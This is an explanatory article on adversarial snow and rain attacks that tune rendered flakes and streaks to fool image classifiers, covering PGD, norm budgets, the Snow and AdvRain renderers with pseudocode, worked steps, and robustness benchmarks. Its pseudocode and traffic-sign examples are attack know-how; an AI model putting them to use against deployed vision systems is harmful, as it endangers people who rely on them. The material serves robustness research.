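# Adversarial snow and rain: attacks that optimise flakes and streaks to fool image classifiers

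## What is an adversarial snow or rain attack?

An adversarial snow or rain attack adds artificial weather to a photograph to make an image classifier mislabel it. A program draws snowflakes, rain streaks or raindrops on the photograph, and an optimiser adjusts their brightness, slant and sometimes position until the classifier gets the photograph wrong. The photograph underneath does not change. These attacks are part of the wider study of adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered so that a model misjudges them.

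*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) includes a pair of pictures with snow added. In one, the snow is drawn at random and has little effect on the classifier. In the other, the flakes are tuned, and the classifier confidently names the wrong class. The tuned picture has the lighter snow, because the flakes grew fainter during the tuning. The October 2023 revision of the paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, measured the effect on 1,000 test images. A ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, labelled 75.2% correctly with no snow, 74.8% under snow with random settings and 3.1% after tuning, so the tuning caused nearly all of the drop. The random snow was evidently gentle, since it lowered accuracy by less than half a point, so these results don't show how the model would do in heavy random snowfall.

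### The classifier, its loss and the attacker

A computer represents an image x as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet (a large public collection of labelled photographs), has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. A classifier f uses a neural network to give every possible label a probability, and f(x) is the label with the highest probability. The true label is y.

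The loss L(f(x), y) measures how badly the network's output probabilities, not just its winning label, fit the true label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network puts on y. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if it is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Training lowers the loss by changing the network's weights while the images stay fixed. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

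How much the attacker knows matters a good deal. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most query the model. NIST acknowledges that full knowledge is a very strong assumption, but justifies white-box tests as a way to measure how well a system withstands the worst possible adversary.

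Work on snow and rain mostly distinguishes attackers by whether they have the model's gradient, which is how fast the loss rises as each input value rises. An attacker without the target model's gradient can still tune the flakes on their own model and then try the finished picture on the target. Snow that Kaufmann and colleagues tuned on the ResNet-50 cut the accuracy of a small vision transformer, a network of quite different design, to 55.5%, against 78.6% under untuned snow. The accuracy of the ResNet-50 itself fell much further.

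### Norms and the perturbation set

An attacker with no limits could replace the photograph altogether, so every attack comes with a budget. Researchers state it with a norm, a measure of the size of a list of numbers δ = (δ₁, …, δ_d). Four are in common use. (L0 is not a norm in the strict mathematical sense, but everybody calls it one.)

| Norm | In words | In symbols | One value changes by 100 | 10,000 values change by 1 |
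|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | how many values change | number of i with δᵢ ≠ 0 | 1 | 10,000 |
| L1 | total change | sum of abs(δᵢ) | 100 | 10,000 |
| L2 | straight-line length | √(sum of δᵢ²) | 100 | 100 |
| L∞ | largest single change | max of abs(δᵢ) | 100 | 1 |

The last two columns describe one picture with a single glaring dot and another with a faint haze over many pixels. The two changes are the same size under L2, but the dot is a hundred times larger under L∞ and the haze is ten thousand times larger under L0. The choice of norm therefore largely determines what an attack may look like. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) gives the standard example of an L∞ budget: a picture that differs from the original by at most 32 in each red, green or blue value. A person can still classify the picture, but a standard network confidently misclassifies it.

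Snow and rain need one more piece, because the attacker does not edit pixels directly. Let A(x, δ) be the altered image that a renderer produces from the photograph x and a list of latent parameters δ, such as the brightness of each flake. The perturbation set is every altered image within the budget ε, the distortion size:

S(x) = { A(x, δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

The attacker searches for the δ within the budget that maximises L(f(A(x, δ)), y), and succeeds if f(A(x, δ)) ≠ y. Kaufmann and colleagues write this search as a minimisation, which must be a mistake, because an attacker who only wants an error has to raise the loss on the true label. Minimising is right for a targeted attack, where the attacker picks a wrong label y′ and lowers the loss on that label, as Kang and colleagues do.

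The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it for pixels. For latent parameters under an L∞ limit it becomes

δ ← Π( δ + α · sign(∇L) )

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns δ to the permitted set if a step leaves it. For L∞, the projection clips each entry of δ to the range [−ε, ε]. The attacker repeats the step tens or hundreds of times.

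PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst image. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around single test images and found that the runs ended at nearly the same loss, which is decent evidence that PGD was getting close to the worst case. But they tested only small pixel changes on two datasets of tiny images, and the settings of a snow renderer may not behave as smoothly. Even for pixel changes, PGD can make a model look more robust than it is. Kaufmann and colleagues report that DINOv2, a large modern vision network, kept 15.3% accuracy against PGD with an L∞ limit of 4/255 (pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1) and 0.0% against a stronger combination of attacks. Accuracy under PGD is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, for snow as well as for pixel changes.

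### Why a few particle settings are not the same as free pixels

The ordinary pixel attack is the special case A(x, δ) = x + δ, in which δ has one entry for every value in the image. Weather attacks have far fewer parameters. In the benchmark snow attack of Kaufmann and colleagues, δ holds the intensities of the individual flakes. In *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception* (2020), Zhai, Juefei-Xu and colleagues tune the intensity, direction and brightness of rain streaks.

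The attacker cannot choose an arbitrary pattern of pixels to suit the network's weaknesses, because the renderer always produces something that looks more or less like snow. But the budget applies to the flakes rather than the pixels, so a flake can greatly change the few pixels it covers. This also means that values of ε from different attacks are not comparable. For medium strength, Kaufmann and colleagues set ε to 4/255 for pixel changes and to 15 for snow, where it limits the L2 norm of the flake settings.

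To get a gradient for the flakes, the attacker uses the chain rule to carry the gradient for the finished picture back through the renderer, so every step of the drawing has to be differentiable. Kang and colleagues call this non-trivial for snow. Averaged over the eight attacks in the 2023 benchmark, a random search with 1,000 tries per image left accuracy at 74.1%, while the gradient search brought it down to 7.2%.

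### Average-case weather and worst-case weather

Before anyone optimised snowflakes to fool classifiers, researchers tested classifiers on random bad weather. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best-known test, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, including snow, to the ImageNet validation photographs at five levels of severity. The program that draws the snow has no access to the classifier. A network's score for each kind of corruption is its total error over the five severities, as a percentage of the total for AlexNet, an older network. ResNet-50 scored 78 on snow, so it made about four errors for every five of AlexNet's.

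A test like this measures average-case robustness, the chance that the classifier is right when the weather comes from some fixed distribution C:

E over c from C of P[ f(c(x)) = y ]

Worst-case robustness replaces the average over weather with a minimum. For each image, it is 1 if the classifier is right on every member of the perturbation set and 0 if a single member defeats it:

E over (x, y) of min over x′ in S(x) of 1[ f(x′) = y ]

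(Hendrycks and Dietterich write the worst case with the minimum outside the probability, which taken literally means one perturbation for all images. Kaufmann and colleagues put it inside, and that is how snow and rain attacks work: every photograph gets its own snowfall.)

Kaufmann and colleagues tested all eight benchmark attacks with and without tuning, and found that models that handle the untuned versions well do not necessarily handle the tuned ones well.

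| ResNet-50 version | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) | Accuracy, untuned attacks | Accuracy, tuned attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 76.7 | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| AugMix (random mixtures of simple image edits) | 65.7 | 59.1% | 3.5% |
| Trained on L2 pixel attacks | 89.0 | 43.2% | 13.9% |

The model that does worst in random conditions does best against an optimiser. These scores are averages over eight attacks, most of them unrelated to weather, but they are reason enough to treat average-case and worst-case robustness as separate claims. A driver in a snowstorm meets something like the average case. A low worst-case score means that some snowfall can fool the model and that gradients can find it, but it doesn't measure how often such a snowfall would occur by chance.

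### The true label has to survive

Kang and colleagues' definition requires that an attack not change the image's true label according to a human, because snow that completely hid a dog would fool any classifier without revealing anything about it. In practice, they use a limit on the distortion size ε as a proxy for this condition. They raise ε until the images start to confuse people, or until even a model trained on that attack drops below 25% accuracy.

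Kaufmann and colleagues tested the condition on paid raters, who chose the right label from a list or marked the picture as too corrupted. With four raters per picture and a majority vote, people labelled 95.4% of clean images and 90.0% of images with tuned snow correctly. Only one of the other seven attacks was harder for them. Snow lowered human accuracy by about five points, so a few of a model's apparent errors may come from pictures that no longer show the labelled object. That cannot explain a fall in model accuracy from 75% to 3%. However, because the raters had a list to choose from, their 90% is hard to compare directly with a classifier's score over 1,000 classes.

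The condition concerns the label, so the change to the image may be visible. Early researchers on adversarial examples mostly looked for changes that nobody could see, and keeping the norm small was a convenient way to get them. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that small norms are a poor test of whether people will notice a change. Shifting a photograph by one pixel is hardly noticeable, yet for most images it is a large change in any Lp norm. They also doubted that real attackers would keep to such limits. Someone who wants a sign misread only needs people not to find the sign suspicious, and snow on a sign is ordinary.

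Zhai and colleagues make their rain visible on purpose and treat it as natural camouflage, arguing that artificial noise may arouse suspicion. Viewers can see the rain but not that it has been tuned. *Attacking Motion Estimation with Adversarial Snow* (2022) reports a similar result for the neighbouring task of estimating how things move between video frames, where its images look no different from images with random snow. The idea also extends to snow that has settled on objects. *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) describes patches of snow on chosen parts of street signs, in digital tests on real signs from Street View, and claims that every sign tried was misclassified. The requirement that people still recognise the object matters more here, since a big enough patch will hide a sign from people too.

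### Adversarial training, and whether it carries over

The main defence is adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked images made against its current weights. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in S(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training of the weights θ on the attacked images. For each small batch of photographs, Kang and colleagues pick a random wrong label for every image, run a short attack (10 steps in most cases) towards that label, and update the weights using only the attacked images. They run new attacks for each batch because the weights have changed since the previous one. For testing they use 200 steps, so that the attacks are stronger than those used in training.

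If the inner loss is small over the whole set S(x), no image in that set can fool the model. This guarantee doesn't cover images outside the set, which real snow or a real attacker may produce. A recurring question in the literature is therefore whether protection against one kind or strength of attack carries over to another.

Training a classifier on pixel attacks gives it some protection against tuned snow. On the 2023 benchmark, a standard ResNet-50 scored 0.1% against tuned snow (the 3.1% above comes from a separate 1,000-image test). A version trained on L∞ pixel attacks at 8/255, with no snow in its training, scored 15.6%, but its accuracy on clean images was 54.5%, compared with 76.1% for the standard model.

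Training a model on larger attacks of one type can make it less robust to other types. Kang and colleagues trained models on L∞ attacks of increasing size and scored them by UAR, where 100 means roughly as robust to an attack as a model trained on that attack. As ε increased from 4 to 32, the score against L∞ rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the mean score against six other attacks, including snow, fell from 42.3 to 31.8. OpenAI describes a similar reversal between L∞ and L1.

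Defending against attacks of different strengths is a separate problem from defending against different kinds of attack. Kang and colleagues draw a new random budget between 0 and ε for the attacks in training because this improves accuracy against weaker attacks, so training only at full strength is evidently not enough. Attacks stronger than those used in training are a greater risk. One of their models, trained on L2 pixel changes, seemed to cope well with images that an attacker had slightly warped, but failed once the warping grew. Snow and rain attacks also vary in particle density, the number of flakes or streaks relative to the number of pixels, which is separate from ε. An attacker can draw twice as many flakes without changing the limit on their settings. The resulting images lie outside the set on which the model trained, and a small loss inside that set implies nothing about them.

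## How does the standard adversarial snow attack work?

Two different attacks are called Snow, because *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* changed considerably between versions. In 2019 and 2020, Kang and colleagues scattered flakes over the photograph and tuned their brightness and slant. In October 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues described a simpler attack that tunes only brightness. The attacker's goal, the limit on strength and the benchmark around the attack also changed, so snow scores from 2020 and 2023 are not on the same scale.

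### The 2020 version

Each flake covers a small region of the image. The program picks the locations at random and keeps them fixed, while the optimiser adjusts each flake's intensity and direction. The flakes fall at differing angles, unlike the random snow of Hendrycks and Dietterich, which falls at one fixed angle. Kang and colleagues say their snow is also faster to draw.

The intensities follow an exponential distribution. To draw from one, take a random number u between 0 and 1 and compute

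s = −m · ln(u)

where m is the mean intensity. About 63% of flakes come out fainter than the mean, and about 5% come out more than three times as bright, so the picture has many faint specks and a few bright flakes. Kang and colleagues say that a fast and differentiable attack hinges on this choice, but they don't explain why. A plausible reason is that the formula is smooth. A rule like "draw a flake wherever the noise exceeds a threshold" has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which gives a gradient method nothing to follow.

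This version is a targeted attack that aims for a random wrong label. Any wrong answer counts as an error, even if it isn't the target. Causing a specific error is harder than causing any error, so a model will usually score somewhat higher under this test than under an untargeted attack of the same strength.

For Snow, the step size is √(0.001 / number of steps), or about 0.0022 for the 200-step test attack and 0.01 for the 10-step attacks used in adversarial training. In total, the test attack can move the flake settings by up to 0.45 and the training attack by up to 0.1. Kang and colleagues repeated their evaluations with 50 steps and found only minor differences, so 200 steps are probably enough for this optimiser, although a better one might still find more damaging snow.

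### The 2023 version

Kaufmann and colleagues start from a sparse tensor, a grid of numbers in which nearly every entry is zero. Each non-zero entry represents one flake, and its value sets the flake's intensity. A convolutional filter, a small array of weights, then slides over the grid and adds a copy of its shape to the snow layer at each non-zero entry, brighter or fainter according to the entry's value. Their Gabor attack uses the same method to add striped patterns instead of flakes.

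The optimiser changes only the non-zero entries. In pseudocode:

```
Given: photograph x, true label y, classifier f, filter K,
       limit ε, step size α, number of steps T

M ← a sparse set of grid cells        (one cell per flake, now fixed)
δ ← random intensities on the cells in M, zero elsewhere
shrink δ if needed so that ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

repeat T times:
    snow ← K convolved with δ
    x′   ← x + snow, clipped to the valid pixel range
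    g    ← gradient of L(f(x′), y) with respect to δ, on M only
    δ    ← δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂
    if ‖δ‖₂ > ε:  δ ← δ · ε / ‖δ‖₂

return x′ drawn with the final δ
```

The sparse grid, the filter, the random start, the L2 limit and the rule about non-zero entries come from Kaufmann and colleagues. They don't specify how the snow layer combines with the photograph or how the optimiser scales its steps, so the pseudocode uses addition and a standard fixed-length step. They also don't say how the program picks the cells, though it presumably does so at random.

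The 2020 version changes three lines. The optimiser also updates each flake's direction and steps against the gradient of the loss on the random wrong label, and the last line of the loop does not use ε (explained below).

### One flake through one step

As an invented example, suppose a picture has three flakes with intensities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Their L2 norm is √(0.04 + 0.16 + 0.16) = 0.6. If ε is also 0.6, the flakes already use the whole budget. The filter covers three pixels in a slanted line, with weights 0.5, 1 and 0.5. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

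1. The renderer multiplies its intensity, 0.2, by the filter weights and adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 to the three pixels. If the photograph has the value 0.3 at all three, the picture now has 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4.
2. The network returns a gradient for every pixel. Say it is 2, 4 and 2 at these three. The chain rule weights them by the filter and adds them up, so the flake's own gradient is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Let the other two flakes have gradients of 0 and 8.
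3. The full gradient (6, 0, 8) has length 10. With α = 0.1, the step adds 0.06, 0 and 0.08, and the intensities become 0.26, 0.40 and 0.48.
4. The norm is now 0.677, which is over the limit. The projection multiplies every intensity by 0.6 / 0.677, which leaves 0.23, 0.35 and 0.43.

The first flake ends up slightly brighter, and its middle pixel rises from 0.50 to 0.53. The second flake loses about a tenth of its brightness, even though the loss doesn't depend on it. This is because a single L2 limit covers all the flakes together, so the optimiser dims the others to brighten the useful ones. To a first approximation, the loss goes up by 6 × 0.03 + 8 × 0.026, or about 0.39.

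With this way of drawing, the background also matters, because a white flake over an already white patch changes nothing. Its gradient is zero, so the attack shifts its brightness to flakes elsewhere.

### Where the flakes are, and how many

Neither paper describes optimising flake locations. The optimiser still has some indirect control over them, because dimming a flake to zero effectively removes it. The attacker can therefore choose which of the randomly placed flakes to keep, but can't add new ones. Some other attacks, unlike Snow, can move their particles.

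In the 2023 construction, the number of non-zero entries sets the number of flakes and the filter sets their size and shape, and the optimiser changes neither the number of entries nor the filter. In the 2020 version, the flakes are likewise "small" regions. Neither paper gives the number of flakes in an image or their size in pixels, and neither does the README that Kang and colleagues published with the earlier code. Its example commands have options for ε, the number of steps and the step size, but none for the number of flakes. Testing a model at another flake density would apparently require changing the program itself.

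Published Snow scores come from a single density that nobody has reported, so they are hard to compare with scores from attacks that state their density.

### What ε limits

In the 2023 version, the L2 limit ε applies to all the flake intensities together, with no separate cap on each flake. If n flakes are equally intense, each can have an intensity of up to ε/√n. At the medium limit of 15, that is 1.5 each for 100 flakes and 0.75 each for 400, so the total intensity rises from 150 to 300. The amount of snow in the picture therefore depends on the number of flakes as well as on ε.

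The 2020 meaning of ε is less clear. Kang and colleagues define ε precisely for some of their other attacks, but for Snow they say only that the latent space does not depend on ε, and that the step size therefore doesn't either. This seems to mean that the optimiser searches the same range of flake settings at every ε, and the renderer then uses ε to make the snow stronger or weaker. If so, there is no clipping of the kind shown in step 4.

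The remaining settings differ as well:

| | 2020 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Images | ImageNet-100 | all of ImageNet, and CIFAR-10 |
| Attacker's goal | one random wrong label | any wrong label |
| Steps | 200 | 100 (CIFAR-10: 20) |
| Step size | √(0.001 / steps) | 0.1 (CIFAR-10: 0.2) |
| Values of ε | 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25, 2, 4, 8 | 10, 15, 25 (CIFAR-10: 3, 4, 5) |

Kang and colleagues used ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet, because adversarial training on the full set takes too much computation. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. The 2020 calibration for CIFAR-10 does not include snow, so results for tuned snow on those images date from 2023 at the earliest.

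Both versions start from random flakes, so chance affects the result, but it seems to matter little when the scores cover a whole test set. Kang and colleagues found minor differences when they repeated part of their evaluation with new random seeds, and Kaufmann and colleagues measured standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.04 percentage points over five seeds for two models. The Kaufmann figures are averages over eight attacks and don't measure variation on a single photograph, where one snowfall may fool the model and the next may not.

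### How Kang and colleagues picked six strengths

Values of ε are not comparable between attacks, so the 2020 benchmark compares attacks by how hard each one is for a model trained on it.

The measure is adversarial training accuracy, or ATA. For an attack A at strength ε, it is the best accuracy that any model trained on A achieves:

ATA(A, ε) = max over ε′ of Acc(A, ε, model trained on A at ε′)

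The training strength ε′ may differ from the test strength ε, because a model trained at another strength sometimes does better. The ImageNet-100 values all come from ResNet-50 models.

The smallest usable ε is the largest one at which an adversarially trained model still does about as well as an ordinary model on clean images, which for ImageNet-100 means within 3 points of 87%. The largest usable ε is the upper limit described earlier, where accuracy falls below 25% or the images confuse viewers. To calibrate the attack, Kang and colleagues double ε repeatedly between these limits and compute ATA each time. They then keep the six values of ε whose ATAs have the smallest total absolute difference from those of the L∞ pixel attack at ε = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

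For snow this gave ε values of 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25, 2, 4 and 8, skipping 0.5 and 1. At the four lower strengths, the accuracy of snow-trained models against snow is within 1.5 points of that of L∞-trained models against L∞. At the two highest, it is about 19 and 28 points higher. Snow-trained models were still 41.2% accurate at ε = 8, well above the 25% cut-off, so the other criterion, human confusion, presumably set the upper limit. Kang and colleagues don't report how they judged when people were confused, so the upper end of the snow range is something of a judgement call.

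### UAR, and what it rewards

With six strengths fixed, the score of a model M against an attack A is its unforeseen attack robustness:

UAR(A, M) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁, M) + … + Acc(A, ε₆, M)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

For snow, the six ATA values add up to 409.1. A model whose six accuracies add up to 200 would therefore score 48.9.

The formula divides one sum by another rather than averaging six separate ratios, because a very low ATA could make one ratio dominate the average. The ATA for the strongest JPEG attack, which alters the compressed form of the image, is only 1.1%. A model that got 2.2% there would have a ratio of 200 at that strength, though it would classify only about one more image in a hundred correctly. Dividing the sums avoids this problem, but it gives more weight to the weak attacks, where accuracies are high.

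A score of 100 is hard to reach even for a model trained on snow, because UAR measures a single model at all six strengths, while ATA takes the best model at each strength. A score above 100 is possible in principle, for example with a larger network than the ResNet-50s used to compute the ATA values.

The 2020 benchmark, ImageNet-UA, averages the UAR over six attacks: L1 pixel changes, Elastic (which warps the image), JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor. This average is called mUAR. The defender may train on any attack outside the six, such as L∞ or L2 pixel attacks. Kang and colleagues advise against training on the six because the benchmark is meant to measure protection against attacks that the defender didn't foresee. They trained 48 models against eight attacks to set up the benchmark. The ATA values are public, so newcomers don't have to repeat this work and need only six test runs per attack.

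### UA2, and the design of the 2023 benchmark

Kaufmann and colleagues rebuilt most of the ImageNet-UA benchmark but kept its name. They wrote nineteen attacks, all but one of them new by their count, and chose eight as the core for their diversity and their effectiveness against models of all sizes: JPEG, Elastic, Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope, Pixel, Snow and Gabor. Snow stayed in the core from the 2020 version, while Fog moved to the eleven extra attacks, which defenders may use to tune their methods.

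The attacker has full white-box access to the model. The defender is not allowed to train on the eight core attacks and must use a model whose gradients the attacker can compute, because defences that merely hide gradients have often failed.

The score is unforeseen adversarial accuracy, or UA2:

UA2(f) = (1/8) × Σ over the eight core attacks A of Acc(A, ε_A, f)

Each attack has a low, a medium and a high ε, so UA2 has three versions. "UA2" without a qualifier means the medium-ε version.

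UA2 is a plain mean of accuracies with no ATA term, so it takes much less work to set up. It doesn't correct for difficulty, so a hard attack lowers every model's average. For example, the standard ResNet-50's accuracies under the eight attacks add up to 12.4 points, including 0.1 from Snow, and dividing by eight gives the reported 1.6%.

UA2 alone doesn't show how well a model handles snow, because snow is only one of the eight attacks it averages. A model that gained 40 points against snow and nothing elsewhere would gain only 5 points of UA2. A model can also do much worse under snow than its UA2 suggests. The largest ConvNeXt-V2 network in the 2023 comparison, a modern image classifier trained without adversarial images, has a UA2 of 17.7% but an accuracy of 0.7% under tuned snow.

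### Whether people can still name the object

In the 2023 human study, people labelled 95.4% of clean pictures and 90.0% of tuned-snow pictures correctly. They marked 4.2% of the clean pictures and 3.2% of the snowy ones as too corrupted or ambiguous to label. On the remaining 0.4% of clean pictures and 6.8% of snowy ones, the raters settled on a wrong label or perhaps had no majority. So when snow got in the way, people mostly chose a wrong label without feeling that the snow hid the object.

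The instructions may have encouraged this, because raters were told that one of the offered labels was present in the image and were asked to avoid the "corrupted" answer unless necessary. They also worked quickly, spending about four seconds per picture at 5 cents a label. With more time, they might have labelled some of those 6.8% correctly, and under neutral instructions they might have marked others as "corrupted".

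The average over the eight attacks was 91.2%. Only Glitch, which greys out the picture and shifts its colours in bands, was harder than snow, at 80.2%. The pictures came from a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes according to the main description, but 100 according to the text shown with the rating form.

Kaufmann and colleagues ran the study to check the medium strength, and they report no human results for snow at ε = 25, the highest setting. The evidence that tuned snow preserves the label is therefore fairly good at ε = 15, but this is untested at ε = 25, so a low model score is harder to interpret there.

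## How are rain streaks generated and optimised?

The streak attack's optimiser can adjust the slant and length of the streaks and the brightness at each point along them, which is much finer control than the one number per flake in the 2023 snow attack. Zhai and colleagues posted the streak attack in September 2020 and revised it in February 2022, and the details below follow the revision. They named it AdvRain and tested it against object detectors as well as classifiers. A later paper, *AdvRain* (2023), describes a different attack with the same name, which puts imitation raindrops on the camera lens and searches for damaging positions.

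### Why a falling drop leaves a streak

A raindrop moves while the camera's shutter is open, so it appears in the picture as a streak. *FluidRain* (2026), a paper on removing rain from video, gives the streak's length as about |u|·T, where u is the velocity of the drop's image across the picture and T is the time the shutter stays open. The streak points along u, which depends on how fast the drop falls, its distance from the camera, the wind and the camera's own movement.

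A large raindrop falls at about 9 metres a second. If the camera's focal length is equivalent to 1,000 pixels and the drop is 5 metres away, the drop's image moves at 1,000 × 9 / 5 = 1,800 pixels a second. A shutter time of a hundredth of a second then gives an 18-pixel streak. A drop 10 metres away leaves a 9-pixel streak. Distance changes the length of the streak but not its direction.

### The rain generator

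Zhai and colleagues simulate the exposure in four steps. In the equations below, θ is a drop's total displacement during the exposure.

1. Draw the drops. The program makes a noise map Z, a grid the size of the picture in which nearly every element is zero. It draws the other elements from U(0.7, 1.0), which means that any value between 0.7 and 1.0 is equally likely. Each non-zero element is a bright dot where a drop starts.

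2. Move them. The program translates the whole map in N small steps and keeps every copy, which makes N + 1 copies with the original:

   Z_i = shift(Z, (i/N) · θ), for i = 0, 1, …, N

3. Merge the copies. Each element p of the rain layer R has its own kernel K_p, which holds one weight for every copy and every colour channel c:

   R_c(p) = Σ over i of K_p(i, c) · Z_i(p)

4. Add the rain to the photograph:

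   x′ = x + R

The kernel in step 3 has size (N + 1) × C × 1 × 1, where C is the number of colour channels. It mixes the copies of the map at a single pixel, whereas the snow filter spreads a flake over neighbouring pixels. The kernel's weights set how much each moment of the exposure contributes. For most pixels on a streak, only one or two copies have a drop there, so the kernel largely sets the streak's brightness at that pixel. Each colour channel has its own weights, so the rain could in principle be slightly tinted.

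Step 2 also has to be differentiable, because the optimiser uses the gradient to adjust the slant of the rain. The usual solution is to allow drop positions between pixels. A drop halfway between two pixels adds half its brightness to each, so a tiny change in θ makes a tiny change in the image.

Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn (2023), in *Distracting Downpour*, attack programs that estimate motion between video frames, and they draw motion blur in nearly the same way. They replace each particle with several copies spaced evenly along its path and divide its opacity equally among them. A longer streak is therefore fainter, as in a real exposure, where a fast drop spends less time in front of each pixel. The kernel formula doesn't enforce this trade-off, so Zhai and colleagues' optimiser can make a streak both long and bright, within the limit on the kernels.

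The method also departs from the physics by moving the whole map together, so all the streaks are parallel and equally long, as if every drop were at the same distance from the camera.

### Three factors and three limits

The attack has no single ε. Each factor has its own limit:

| Factor | What it controls | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Noise map Z | intensity of the rain, through the number of drops | ε_n = 0.005 |
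| Displacement θ | direction and length of the streaks | ε_θ = 0.2 |
| Kernels K | brightness and smoothness of the streaks | ε_k = 0.3 |

The first of these is a particle density, although it is written as ε. It limits the share of non-zero elements in the noise map. The attack on Inception v3, an image classifier from 2015, uses images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 89,401 positions, so a limit of 0.005 allows about 447 drops. The snow benchmarks report no such number.

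The streak length that ε_θ = 0.2 allows depends on the unit. Software for shifting images commonly uses coordinates that run from −1 to 1 across the picture, so a shift of 0.2 would be a tenth of the width, or about 30 pixels here. If ε_k caps each weight separately, a drop of full brightness can add at most 0.3 to a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 of the 255 brightness levels.

The search is a loop like the one for snow, with 20 steps:

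```
Given: photograph x, true label y, classifier f,
       limits ε_n, ε_θ, ε_k, translation steps N,
       attack steps S = 20

Z ← zero, except for a share ε_n of elements drawn from U(0.7, 1.0)
θ, K ← starting values within their limits

repeat S times:
    for i = 0 … N:  Z_i ← Z shifted by (i/N) · θ
    R  ← at each element, the kernel-weighted sum of Z_0 … Z_N
    x′ ← x + R, clipped to the valid pixel range
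    g  ← gradient of L(f(x′), y) with respect to the rain factors
    move the rain factors a small step along g
    return each factor to its own limit

return x′ drawn with the final factors
```

The kernels give the optimiser most of its freedom. For example, with 447 drops and an invented setting of N = 10, each streak has 11 points. Across three colour channels, the optimiser then has 447 × 11 × 3 = 14,751 weights that affect the picture (fewer if streaks overlap). A snow attack with 447 flakes would have 447 numbers to adjust. The streak attack is still far more limited than one that can freely change all 268,203 values in the photograph, but it can adjust the brightness of the streaks almost pixel by pixel.

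### One drop through one step

Suppose a drop has brightness 0.8, N is 3, and θ moves the drop three pixels down, so its four copies land on four pixels in a column. Let the kernel weights at these pixels be 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, the same for all colours.

The rain layer is then 0.08, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.08. Adding this to a background of 0.4 gives 0.48, 0.64, 0.64 and 0.48, a short streak that fades at both ends.

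Suppose the loss gradients at these pixels are 1, −2, 3 and 0. The chain rule multiplies them by the drop's brightness, which gives weight gradients of 0.8, −1.6, 2.4 and 0. A step of 0.05 in the direction of each gradient's sign changes the weights to 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.1. The third exceeds the cap of 0.3, so the projection resets it to 0.3. The new rain layer is 0.12, 0.20, 0.24 and 0.08, and to a first approximation the loss rises by 1 × 0.04 + (−2) × (−0.04) = 0.12.

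The optimiser brightened one part of the streak and dimmed another, which the snow attack can't do within a flake. Each weight has its own cap, so streaks don't share a budget as the flakes do, and adding drops only adds weights to tune.

### How much the density matters

Zhai and colleagues varied the three limits one after another on 1,000 photographs from a set made for a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. They attacked Inception v3 with access to its gradients. The last column below is calculated for 11-pixel streaks that don't overlap.

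| Density limit ε_n | Drops per image | Attack success rate | Images of 1,000 that survive | Share of pixels under a streak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 89 | 81.5% | 185 | 1.1% |
| 0.005 | 447 | 98.6% | 14 | 5.5% |
| 0.02 | 1,788 | 99.9% | 1 | 22% |

With 89 drops, the attack fools the model on four images out of five, leaving 185 that the model still classifies correctly. Using five times as many drops reduces that number to 14. Then quadrupling the number of drops fools the model on 13 of those 14.

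Density thus strongly affects the success rate when there are few drops, but these numbers understate its effect when there are many, because the success rate has little room to rise once nearly every image is misclassified. A more robust model than an unprotected Inception v3 might show a large difference between 447 and 1,788 drops. The same ceiling affects the tests of the other two factors. If they started from the default setting, which has a 98.6% success rate, raising the limit on θ or on the kernels could add at most 1.4 points.

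In the series for θ, the success rate of 9.5% at 0.4 is almost certainly a misprint, probably a missing digit. Raising the limit only adds pictures to the perturbation set, so any rain that fooled the model at 0.2 is still available at 0.4. An optimiser may search a larger set less well, but it would hardly lose nine-tenths of its successes.

The number of particles also matters in motion estimation, even when they are random. Schmalfuss and colleagues added unoptimised white particles to film frames and measured how far the predicted motion shifted. For one estimator, RAFT, the average shift was 1.39 pixels with 1,000 particles and 9.81 with 5,000. Longer streaks had a smaller, opposite effect. At 3,000 particles, the longest blur reduced the shift from 5.03 pixels to 3.50, probably because blur spreads each particle's brightness thinly. That result may not apply to the streak attack, whose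 kernels can restore the lost brightness.

### Does it look like rain?

Zhai and colleagues describe their rain as realistic in appearance. Their realism study used 30 raters and 10 images from each source. If every rater saw every image, there are 300 judgements for each source, but they all concern the same ten pictures, so the choice of photographs could shift the result noticeably.

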